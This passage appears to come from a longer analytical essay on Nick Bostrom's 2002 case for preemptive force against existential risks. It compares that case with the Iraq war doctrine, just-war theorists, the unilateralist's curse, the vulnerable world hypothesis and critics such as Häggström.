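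Bostrom was also less sure in 1997. He cited von Neumann and Russell as supporters of a preemptive strike on the Soviet Union, which overstates the evidence about Russell. He then said that he did not know what would have been best, even with hindsight, and that perhaps only luck had prevented a third world war.

Bostrom presented an early version of the paper in April 2001, at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. On 12 May he announced that a presentable text was online. In the abstract he posted that day, he says the paper has several implications for policy and ethics but does not mention preemptive force. An undated notice on the Foresight site, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, does not mention it either. There he describes the text as a "beefed-up version" of his talk that pays particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology.

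Bostrom probably wrote the section on force before September 11, though these announcements are not proof of this. According to a footnote in the published version, a passage two sections later, which recommends more spending on counter-terrorism, civil defense and protection against epidemics, "was written before the 9-11 tragedy". Part of the policy chapter therefore existed before the attacks, and Bostrom had already held the view underlying the section on force for four years. He could still have revised that section afterwards. The Oxford University archive dates the paper's publication to 1 March 2002, about half a year before the US government set out its own doctrine of preemption and asked Congress to authorize a war against Iraq.

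## The Iraq war and the debate over preventive force, 2002 to 2008

There is no evidence that Bostrom's paper influenced the American decision to invade Iraq. In a note to the published version, Bostrom says that US defense priorities have shifted since September 11 in the direction he wanted, but he means programs such as counter-terrorism and epidemic control, not attacks on other countries. Still, President George W. Bush's administration made a case for force that resembled his in several ways, and went to war within a year of making it. The war is therefore a useful test of how such reasoning works when a government relies on it.

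### From imminent attacks to gathering dangers

Bush (2002), in *Graduation Speech at West Point*, outlined the argument to army cadets on 1 June. He said that deterrence means nothing against terrorist networks that have no country to defend, and that containment fails when dictators can secretly give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists. The September 11 attacks had cost their organizers much less than the price of a tank. He concluded that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long".

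In September the administration made this a legal claim in its National Security Strategy. The fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, starts from the customary rule that a state may act against an imminent attack. Lawyers had usually judged imminence by visible preparations, such as armies mobilizing. The administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" would not prepare visibly, because they could hide their weapons, deliver them covertly and use them without warning. It therefore wanted to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to these enemies' capabilities and aims, and to act even when the time and place of the attack were uncertain.

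It is sensible not to require knowledge of when and where an attack will come, because a bomb in a shipping container might be hours from exploding without anybody outside the plot knowing. But a test without that requirement can't distinguish such a plot from a hostile government that seeks weapons for decades without ever planning to use them. O'Hanlon and Rice (2002), in *The New National Security Strategy and Preemption*, observed that the Bush administration had broadened preemption to include preventive war. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, says that the administration was claiming a right to preventive war under a less controversial name. He quotes Vice President Dick Cheney, who in October 2003 mocked critics for objecting that the Iraqi threat had not been imminent. Cheney didn't dispute their point but thought it didn't matter, and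 asked since when tyrants had announced their intentions before striking.

### How the doctrine compares with Bostrom's argument

The administration feared much smaller harms than Bostrom did. It conceded that none of the new threats rivaled the destructive power of the Soviet arsenal. Even a nuclear explosion in an American city would not be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would recover. His claim that sovereignty must give way applies only when everyone's survival is at stake, so it does not support a war to prevent a lesser catastrophe.

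Bostrom also limited his argument to cases where inaction would lead to catastrophe with high probability, whereas the administration set no minimum probability and held that the case for action grew with the size of the threat. According to an article in Just Security, the administration believed that international law allowed a first strike even where the probability of a future attack was "relatively low". Without a requirement of high probability, expected-value reasoning tends to turn into treating small risks of catastrophe as certainties. The journalist Ron Suskind later reported that Cheney wanted the government to respond to a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as if it were a certainty.

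The difference over last resort is partly one of wording. Bostrom would permit force only if all efforts at persuasion had failed. The administration promised to weigh the consequences of its actions and to strengthen diplomacy and export controls, but it did not say that these had to fail first, and in practice it did not wait for them to fail. UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. Their chief, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the remaining work would take months, but the invasion began on 20 March.

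Both arguments allow a state to act without the Council. The administration wrote in the Strategy that "we will not hesitate to act alone, if necessary", a line the philosopher John Lango quotes in discussing preventive war. But it spoke of threats to the United States, its allies and its friends, which at least resembles self-defense. Bostrom's coalition acts for humanity as a whole and needs a wider kind of authority. The administration also avoided a direct legal test of its new doctrine. In its letter to the Council at the start of the war, it relied mainly on resolutions dating back to the 1991 Gulf War.

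The targets differ as well. In Bostrom's scenario, any state that refuses regulation is a target, and it can avoid attack by accepting the same limits as everyone else. The administration picked out rogue states by their character, including how they treated their own people and whether they hated the United States, and a government cannot easily satisfy an opponent who objects to its character. PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) described the doctrine as supporting a possible campaign to oust Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, a much larger aim than inspecting his laboratories.

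### What the United States expected to find in Iraq, and what it found

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear program. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that Iraq had, by a conservative estimate, 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agent.

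Even if Iraq had weapons, it did not necessarily plan to use them. In a letter to the Senate that same October, the CIA disclosed testimony from an intelligence official who thought Iraq was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons in the foreseeable future. The official thought the likelihood would be pretty high if the United States attacked first and Saddam felt he was in extreme trouble. By the agency's own judgment, then, a preventive war could cause the attack it was meant to prevent.

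After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to look for the weapons. Its final report, in 2004, found that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had made no concerted effort to restart the nuclear program. The team found only a small number of old chemical munitions. But it concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his capability once sanctions ended, and that he had been ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. In 2005, a presidential commission reported that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

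The Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries ran with the World Health Organization, estimated that 151,000 people had died violently by June 2006, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. Nearly 4,500 American service members died in the war. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the US had spent $815 billion on the war by 2014. In 2023, Brown University's Costs of War project estimated a total of about $2.9 trillion, which includes fighting in Syria and the care of veterans until 2050.

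These harms do not by themselves refute Bostrom's argument. About 6.3 billion people were alive in 2003, so a war that killed 151,000 would, in expectation, save more lives than it took if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 40,000. But no intelligence service can measure a change that small.

The more serious lesson is that even fairly accurate intelligence can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that one in ten suspected governments has a secret program, and that an intelligence service detects 90% of the real programs but also wrongly reports 20% of the innocent governments. Out of 100 suspects, it will correctly report 9 and wrongly report 18, so if every reported government is attacked, two strikes in three will hit a country that has no program. Iraq was in some ways an easy case, because the dispute was over physical objects that inspectors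 could look for. In the assembler scenario, the dispute would mostly be over what people might do in the future, which nobody can inspect.

Intelligence agencies can also underestimate weapons programs. After the 1991 war, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program was much further along than outsiders had believed, which helps explain why officials assumed the worst in 2002. Waiting for better evidence is therefore not always safe. But a government's secrecy is weak evidence of guilt, because it may have reasons to seem dangerous even when it is not, as Saddam did.

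The war also made later threats harder to act on. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) pointed out that the administration declined to use force against North Korea even after it was clear that the country was reprocessing enough spent fuel for six or more bombs. The article criticized the near-unilateral use of preventive force in pursuit of very ambitious ends more than the idea itself, and recommended keeping the option while giving up unilateral wars of regime change. Bostrom's version fits this advice in calling for no more force than is necessary, but does not fit the advice to avoid acting alone.

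### Luban and the value of a rule against striking first

The legal philosopher David Luban argued in *Preventive War* (2004) that the ban on preventive war is justified because a general permission to attack distant threats would make war too frequent and too routine. His argument does not appeal to the sanctity of borders.

Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, builds on work by the strategist Thomas Schelling to explain how a rule against striking first makes rivals safer. When the rule is well established, each of two rivals expects the other to hold back, so waiting is safer than fighting. Because this is true for both, each has good reason to expect restraint. If preventive war is permitted, each has more reason to fear an attack, and that fear makes each more dangerous to the other. Either could then claim to be acting in self-defense, even if both wanted only to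 be left alone.

Luban rejects a general doctrine of preventive war but makes an exception for rogue states, by which he means states that combine militarism, an ideology favoring violence, a record of violence and a growing capacity to do harm. Few states fit this description, so permission to attack them should not make every pair of rivals afraid of each other. Iraq had the record of violence, but in 2003 it did not have the growing arsenal, so applying the exception correctly depends on accurate intelligence. Shue reads Luban as largely defending the Bush policy, which seems too harsh because Luban rejects the general doctrine. But Shue is right that a vague list of targets brings the fear back, because governments that aren't on the list may suspect that they are.

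Luban's exception would permit a strike in the assembler case if the refusing state were a rogue state building up its capacity to attack, but not if it were a peaceful country that wanted assemblers for its industry. Luban also excludes threats whose gravity does not depend on the target's intentional acts, arguing that including them would justify too many wars. That seems to rule out bombing a country because a stranger might one day steal its technology, though Bostrom could reply that going ahead without safeguards is itself an intentional act.

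Luban's method of looking for the rule with the best consequences gives Bostrom more support than the rule Luban proposes. The method might allow a narrow exception for near-certain extinction, because the exception would permit very few wars. But governments might not keep to it. Those that exaggerate ordinary threats would probably exaggerate this one too, and the exception would be worth having only if the good it did in real cases outweighed the harm it did in false ones.

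Shue concedes that the spiral of fear does not apply to what he calls predatory terrorists, who will try to kill people whatever anyone else does. The lone psychopath in Bostrom's scenario is like them, and threatening him makes nobody less safe. But the coalition would be attacking a government, which does respond to fear, perhaps by hiding its assemblers or turning them into weapons.

### McMahan on attacking people who have done no wrong

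McMahan thinks that even a correct prediction leaves a moral problem. In his view, people can be justly attacked only if they have done something that makes them liable to attack, meaning that force would not wrong them. It is not enough that the attack would prevent harm. He illustrates the difference with two invented cases.

In the first case, an illness will soon paralyze you, and an enemy has made detailed plans to kill you while you are helpless. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill him now, although no attack is imminent, because his planning makes him responsible for the danger. In the second case, a five-year-old's genes give him a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer. Confining him for life might be permissible, but it would still wrong him, since he has done nothing, and society would owe him compensation.

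McMahan believes preventive war could in principle resemble the first case. A country might commit an offense that also increases the risk of a future attack, or its leaders might plan one. If Iraq had held the weapons in 2003, it would have been violating the 1991 ceasefire, and that offense together with the danger might have made it liable to attack. McMahan is also sympathetic to Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, partly because he believed nobody died in it. In fact, the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, although Israel had timed it to limit casualties.

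Most preventive wars are closer to the second case, because the people killed are rarely the ones who did the planning. In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures*, McMahan imagines leaders secretly planning a war of aggression a year ahead while their soldiers train at their bases, unaware of the plan. These soldiers may have taken on a little responsibility for what their leaders do by enlisting. But some were forced to join, others would refuse to fight in an unjust war, and others will have left the army before it starts, and an attacker cannot tell them apart. The political scientist Michael Doyle had proposed judging preventive action by its lethality, likelihood, legitimacy and legality, and McMahan suggested adding liability.

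He interprets last resort more permissively than many just war theorists do. He reads it as a requirement of necessity, so a state need not try every alternative if it can stop the threat now but could not later. For a technology that spreads quickly, this test is more workable than Bostrom's requirement that all persuasion fail first.

McMahan's account of liability fits the assembler case badly, because his examples all involve somebody who may attack later, and a careless state may not intend to attack anyone. Its leaders might still be liable for recklessly endangering the world. Its scientists, guards and conscripts would bear much less responsibility, and people living near the laboratory would bear none. A strike that killed them would therefore need a different justification. McMahan says the ban on deliberately attacking the innocent can be overridden only if not fighting would be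 disastrous from an impartial point of view. Extinction meets that standard, so he would probably have to permit the strike if Bostrom's factual assumptions held. But the strike would still wrong many of the people it harmed, and the coalition would owe them the compensation that Bostrom only tentatively suggests.

### Making governments answer for their claims

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane are more interested in holding governments accountable for misusing preventive force than in finding the right exception. They start from the basic human rights of all people, so they count the lives of the target's citizens as well as the attacker's. They also take the danger of waiting seriously, noting that Britain and France had better evidence about Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that by then Germany was harder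 to stop.

Their procedure has five steps.

1. A government that wants to use preventive force makes a contract with a diverse group of states, as a condition of getting authorization.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to let an impartial body evaluate its actions later.
3. If the Council blocks the proposal, the government may take its case to a coalition of democratic states, which has its own accountability rules.
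4. After the intervention, the impartial body checks whether both supporters and opponents made accurate claims, and whether the force was proportionate.
5. Depending on what it finds, the states that intervened or the states that opposed them face sanctions.

Because a powerful country might refuse to pay penalties, Buchanan and Keohane suggest that it deposit assets in escrow before it uses force. The Council could keep the country from vetoing the verdict by agreeing beforehand to treat votes on the evaluation and the penalties as procedural, since the veto does not apply to procedural votes. If the evaluators found the war unjustified, the country would also lose much of its control over decisions in any territory it occupied.

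Under these rules the United States would have had to stake money and influence on its claims about Iraq, which might have made it examine them more carefully. It already had some financial reason to seek the Council's approval, but evidently not enough to deter it from invading without authorization. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Council had authorized, while the United States was paying more than 80% of the cost in Iraq when Buchanan and Keohane wrote.

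The scheme could authorize a strike in the assembler case, even over a veto, if the coalition of democracies found the evidence convincing, but it would not permit a state to attack on its own judgment. The later evaluation would be much harder than in Iraq, because inspectors could establish whether the laboratory had an assembler but not whether somebody would eventually have used one to kill everyone. And if opponents blocked a strike and the catastrophe followed, nobody would be left to punish them. Governments would therefore have more to fear from supporting an unnecessary strike than from blocking a necessary one, a bias that is healthy for ordinary threats but could be fatal when the threat is extinction.

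After the invasion, the UN Secretary-General appointed a panel chaired by Anand Panyarachun, a former prime minister of Thailand. *A more secure world* (United Nations, 2004), the panel's report, gave a more conservative answer. The panel accepted that a state may defend itself against an imminent attack, and that some distant threats may justify force. But it argued that a government with good evidence of a distant threat should take it to the Security Council. If the Council refuses to authorize force, the panel reasoned, there is by definition still time to try persuasion, deterrence and containment, and to raise the military option again. The panel also argued that letting one state act preventively on its own would mean letting every state do so.

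The panel proposed that the Council weigh five things before authorizing force: how serious the threat is, whether the purpose is proper, whether force is the last resort, whether the means are proportional, and whether action is likely to do more good than harm. Governments left these criteria out of the declaration they adopted at the UN's 2005 World Summit.

In the panel's view, the Security Council could authorize an attack on an assembler program, and no state could attack without that authorization. This is also existing law, and it might work against a small country that had alarmed all the great powers. The panel's argument about time is less convincing here because, as Oakley argues, the last real chance to act can pass long before any attack is near. If a permanent member vetoed the action, anyone who accepted Bostrom's premises would again have to ask whether a state may act alone.

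## Bostrom's later work on acting alone and on global policing

In his best-known later paper on existential risk, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) restates the maxipok rule and still describes the problem he had once proposed to solve by force, in which a single defector cancels the benefit of everyone else's restraint. But he doesn't repeat his call for a readiness to strike first, or say what the other states should do about the defector.

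He adds a warning that fits the Iraq war closely, though he does not mention it. He writes that few institutions act well on hypothetical dangers and that "speculative risk-mongering could be exploited to rationalize self-serving aggressive action". He thinks that clumsy attempts to act rationally could easily increase existential risk overall. A government could accept this warning and still think that the assembler scenario justified a war, so it is not a retraction. But he now worries about leaders who are too eager to use force, whereas in 2002 he worried that the public would be too slow to support it.

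Figures in the same paper seem to make force easier to justify. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth at least 100 million lives. By this arithmetic, a war that killed ten million people would save at least as many in expectation if it lowered the risk by one in a billion. Bostrom doesn't apply the figures to war, but anybody who counts future people this way needs another reason to reject very large wars fought for very small reductions in risk.

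Bostrom notes that when an analysis gives a catastrophe a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis has a serious flaw may be much larger. Suppose military planners put the chance that a strike will start a nuclear war at one in a million. If one such analysis in a hundred is badly wrong, and war follows in a tenth of those cases, the chance of war is about one in a thousand. An error of that size would far exceed any benefit measured in billionths.

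### *Superintelligence* and the American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom returned to first strikes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he discusses them as history and prediction rather than advice. He asks what a project would do if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He compares such a project to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. The United States could have threatened or attacked any country that tried to build its own bombs, the course he again attributes to Russell and von Neumann, or used its monopoly to bargain for a strong world government. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes the same two options and calls the nuclear strike malign and the Baruch Plan a version of the more benign course.

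Bostrom thinks a government might not use such an advantage partly because humans are averse to risk, and that an AI might not share this aversion. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of the book, one reader suggested that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, while an AI that cared about the very long term might accept. Another doubted that the American advantage was decisive. The Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe. This is a good objection, given how few bombs the United States had at the time. If even a nuclear monopoly did not guarantee a decisive strike, Bostrom's 2002 requirement that an intervention be decisive is very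 hard to meet.

Bostrom also predicts in the book that a powerful state might destroy a foreign superintelligence project it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. He does not say that the state would be right to do so. The prediction implies that weak countries would be attacked more readily than strong ones, whether or not their projects were more dangerous.

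### How the unilateralist's curse works

The 2002 argument leaves each state to judge for itself whether the conditions for a strike hold. Bostrom's most useful later work on that problem is about acting alone in general, and none of its main examples is a war. It first appeared as a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), and was published in revised form as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

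In one of their examples, any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic government estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead. The cooling also affects the nineteen countries that decided against it.

The model is simple. Suppose that *N* states could each carry out a strike whose true value to the world is *V*\*. Each state's estimate equals *V*\* plus a random error, independent of the other states' errors, and each state strikes if its estimate is above zero. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. If the strike would really do harm, so that *V*\* is negative, the chance that any given state wrongly favors it is

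*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*),

and the chance that at least one state does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

If five states each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a strike justified, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. With ten such states it is 65%.

Every state in this model wants what is best for the world, and its estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The group goes wrong because the highest estimate decides what happens. As the group grows, the average of its independent estimates usually gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it. Auctions have the same problem. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

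The 41% figure holds only if the states' errors are independent, but governments share intelligence. If all five states relied on one source and always reached the same verdict, the chance of a mistaken strike would be 10%. Their agreement would then add very little evidence beyond one state's verdict, because all five verdicts would rest on the same information.

The curse also applies to the states that develop dangerous technologies. If twenty governments could build an assembler and nineteen think it too risky, the twentieth may still build it in good faith. The model therefore supports Bostrom's 2002 expectation that some country will go ahead, but it also gives a reason to distrust any country that volunteers to stop it.

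Bostrom and colleagues describe a real case of someone acting alone out of fear of a rival's weapon. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat.

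### What the remedies imply for a first strike

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone able to act alone for the common good should do so less often, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They suggest three ways to follow it.

States could begin by pooling their evidence and reasoning. This would have helped with Iraq, but it is difficult when the evidence would expose a spy or warn the target. Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share. If a government circulated the instructions for a replicator to prove that it was easy to make, others could use them to make one.

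A state could also correct its own estimate of a strike's value by assuming that it is the most enthusiastic of all the states able to act, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the item seems to be worth. In an example where both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of one, the best rule is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, or above 1 if there are four. *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online essay, makes the related point that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw that affects any group of agents, however rational. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can do these calculations well.

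Even a perfectly rational government would struggle to know how far to correct. In the model, other states hold back only because they think the act is harmful, but real states may think a strike necessary and hope another state will take on the burden, which is the free-riding Bostrom described in 2002. Their inaction is then much weaker evidence that the strike is a mistake.

The last option is for each state to leave the decision to the group, whatever it privately believes. States could obey existing institutions, hold a majority vote, or, if no vote is possible, act only if they expect that a majority would agree. Deciding who should vote is difficult. A vote among states able to carry out a strike would exclude states that never built such forces because they thought them a bad idea, and most of the people a war would affect. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding any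 state that intends to go ahead regardless of the result.

A coalition of the kind Bostrom imagined in 2002 would not automatically solve the problem. If one government recruits four others that already agree with it, their support shows little unless one knows how many others it asked, whereas a vote also counts the governments that refuse.

Requiring everyone's consent creates the opposite problem, in which one mistaken state can block an action the world needs. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and their main example is the veto in the UN Security Council. If a strike is necessary and each of the five permanent members has a 10% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one vetoes it is again 41%. Their advice to obey institutions applies only where universal obedience would lift the curse, so it doesn't mean that states should always obey the Council.

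The table compares three rules for five states that judge independently. Each state has a 10% chance of favoring an unnecessary strike and a 60% chance of favoring a necessary one.

| Rule | Chance of an unnecessary strike | Chance of a necessary strike |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any one state may act | 41% | 99% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 68% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 8% |

A majority vote looks best for most purposes, but it may not be when extinction is at stake. Suppose only one alarm in a hundred is real. With these figures, letting any state act does better than voting only if missing a real threat is at least 130 times as bad as an unnecessary strike. The death of eight billion people is 8,000 times as bad as a strike that kills a million, so the curse does not by itself rule out unilateral force in the extreme case. It does rule it out if an unnecessary strike would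 kill more than about 60 million people on average, as an attack on a major nuclear power easily could.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, since many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably opposed it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay by a critic, emphasizes their concession about history.

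Law, expense and fear of retaliation already discourage states from striking first, so adding a rule of deference could make them too passive. But these restraints are weakest when a strong state faces a weak one, and they did not prevent the invasion of Iraq. A government that finds itself nearly alone in wanting such a war should probably take that as a serious warning, though not as proof that it is wrong.

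### The vulnerable world hypothesis

A vote cannot help if the world has no means of controlling a dangerous technology once it appears. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and it could not be uninvented.

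He illustrates the danger with an alternative history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. In his version, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of metal, two sheets of glass and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or get rid of the ingredients. Even if almost everybody behaved well, a few people would use the method out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened, and they would destroy many cities.

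The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

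Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15% of the population was more than a billion people, but their deaths would still be well short of extinction. Applying the 2002 argument to this lower threshold would permit force in many more situations.

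Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes":** individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike":** powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming":** a great many people have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating.
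- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets":** a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people go ahead because they wrongly think it worth taking.

A strike on a laboratory would help in very few of these cases. In a Type-1 case, the knowledge spreads and the materials may be everywhere, so bombing only delays the danger at best. In a Type-2a case between equals, the readiness to strike first makes the world unsafe. Type-2b damage comes from millions of people rather than one facility. With a Type-0 technology, nobody may recognize the danger in time, and a state that did would look much like the mistaken optimist in the unilateralist's curse.

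Bostrom's general answer to Type-1 dangers is extremely effective preventive policing, in which a state can watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. His deliberately sinister illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behavior, and officers can send a drone or the police. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world economic output.

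Bostrom also considers a domestic version of preventive war, in which a government might detain anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after a few great cities had been destroyed. He is describing what frightened people might accept, not recommending it. But detention of this kind raises the same moral problem that McMahan raised about attacking people who have done no wrong, and Bostrom expects the problem to be worst when the danger is most obvious.

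### What happens to a state that refuses

Domestic policing is not enough if one country declines to do it. Bostrom imagines a biological discovery that would let a single person start a pandemic that killed billions. Every state would then have to monitor its population or find an equally reliable safeguard. A state that refused would be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, and other states would have "ground for complaint".

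This language is much milder than the 2002 charge of aggression, but it demands more of states. A well-run democracy that values personal freedom or has a constitutional right to privacy could offend by failing to watch its own citizens closely enough, even if its government wasn't developing dangerous technology. If other states ever moved from complaining to using force, their possible targets would include countries that no earlier doctrine of preventive war would have covered.

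Bostrom looks to stronger global governance in the paper, and does not say that other states should attack such a country. Stronger governance could make states cooperate when civilization is at stake, even if they have strong incentives to refuse. In the "safe first strike" case, he writes, an effective global institution could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal in case some country tried to rebuild. This is close to what Baruch wanted in 1946, and it also depends ultimately on force.

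Bostrom also accepts that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough in theory if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in a sufficiently dire emergency. The capacity he describes need not work by "fully legitimate means". He adds in a note that imposing a solution may be faster than negotiating one but requires overwhelming power, and that a world with a state that powerful already has a weak form of global government.

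This is the closest the paper comes to the 2002 recommendation. It is narrower in one respect, because it applies to a power that can already impose its will, whereas a strike by one of several rivals might only start a war. It also leaves a large gap, the case in which no state is dominant when the danger appears. Someone would then have to become dominant first, and the attempt could cause the conflict that global governance is supposed to prevent.

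Bostrom thinks it unwise to wait for a clear emergency before building these capacities. Treaties can take decades and a surveillance system many years, and there might be only days of warning. A government might therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that this could make oppression more likely and suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use it. He had made a stronger claim in 2013, that monitoring the whole world without adequate safeguards would itself create existential risks.

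Bostrom claims that the chance of a black ball is one reason for surveillance and global governance, which people must weigh against other reasons he mostly leaves aside. He does not claim that these measures are desirable overall. Anyone who cites the paper in favor of force should be equally cautious, because it shows at most that a world without strong institutions might face emergencies in which every option is terrible.

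### Bostrom on AI since 2025

In his recent work on AI, Bostrom gives more attention to cooperation and to the harms of delay. In a 2025 working paper on "open global investment", he proposed that companies developing AGI (AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks) should have shareholders from many countries and operate within rules set by a government. He thought this more practical than several alternatives, including a national project like the one that built the atomic bomb. Shared ownership would also give other countries less reason to attack a project, although a small stake might not reassure a government that feared for its survival.

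In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom compared developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considered only the interests of people already alive, and found that it would often be best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He warned that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, a strike that delayed it by ten years might lead to hundreds of millions of additional deaths. Bostrom's 2013 figures support accepting the delay, because ten years matter little compared with 10<sup>16</sup> future people. People who agree about how dangerous an AI project is may therefore still disagree about using force against it, partly because they give different weight to future people.

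## Critics who say the argument justifies war too easily

Critics of Bostrom have paid more attention to his calculations about future people than to his passage on preemptive force. They worry that anyone who takes the calculations literally could justify a terrible war by pointing to a tiny probability. The best-known example comes from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who shares many of Bostrom's fears about extinction.

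### A doomsday weapon somewhere in Germany

In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström imagines the head of the CIA briefing the US president on credible evidence that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is working on a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity. The lunatic has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and nobody knows who or where he is. Häggström suggests that a president who accepted Bostrom's argument and worked through the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

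He is referring to the argument about how much a small reduction in extinction risk is worth. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 7.4 billion people alive in 2016 amounts to about 7,400 expected deaths, far fewer than the roughly 82 million people who lived in Germany that year, so a president who counted only living people would never consider the attack on Germany. But if he also counts the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in Bostrom's 2013 paper, the expected loss rises to 10 billion lives, about 120 times Germany's population. By that calculation, the attack would be worthwhile even if the lunatic had only a one-in-100-million chance of succeeding.

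Häggström warned policymakers about the argument. He was extremely uneasy that politicians might treat it as "a guide to policy worth taking literally", because this reminded him of the old excuse that one can't make an omelet without breaking eggs. He did not reject the concern with extinction itself. Bergström (2016), reviewing *Here Be Dragons* in a Swedish philosophy journal, reads him as torn between accepting and resisting the conclusion that humanity should put nearly all the resources it can muster into lowering the risk of extinction.

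The president's arithmetic may well be wrong. A nuclear attack in the middle of Europe could draw in other nuclear powers, and if it raised the chance of human extinction by more than one in a million, it would add more risk than it removed. This reply is correct, but it does not explain what is wrong with the attack. Most people would object because it would murder 82 million people who had done nothing, and they would object just as strongly if there were no danger of a wider war. The example therefore counts against the view that expected numbers of lives settle such questions.

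This example counts for less against Bostrom's 2002 argument. One in a million is far below the high probability he required, and the president has not even tried asking the German government for help. There is also a good moral reason to require a high probability, though Bostrom does not give it. If a catastrophe is 90% likely, the people killed in a strike would probably have died anyway, along with everyone else, but if the chance is one in a million, they would almost certainly have lived. A person could therefore accept the first strike and reject the second without any view about the far future.

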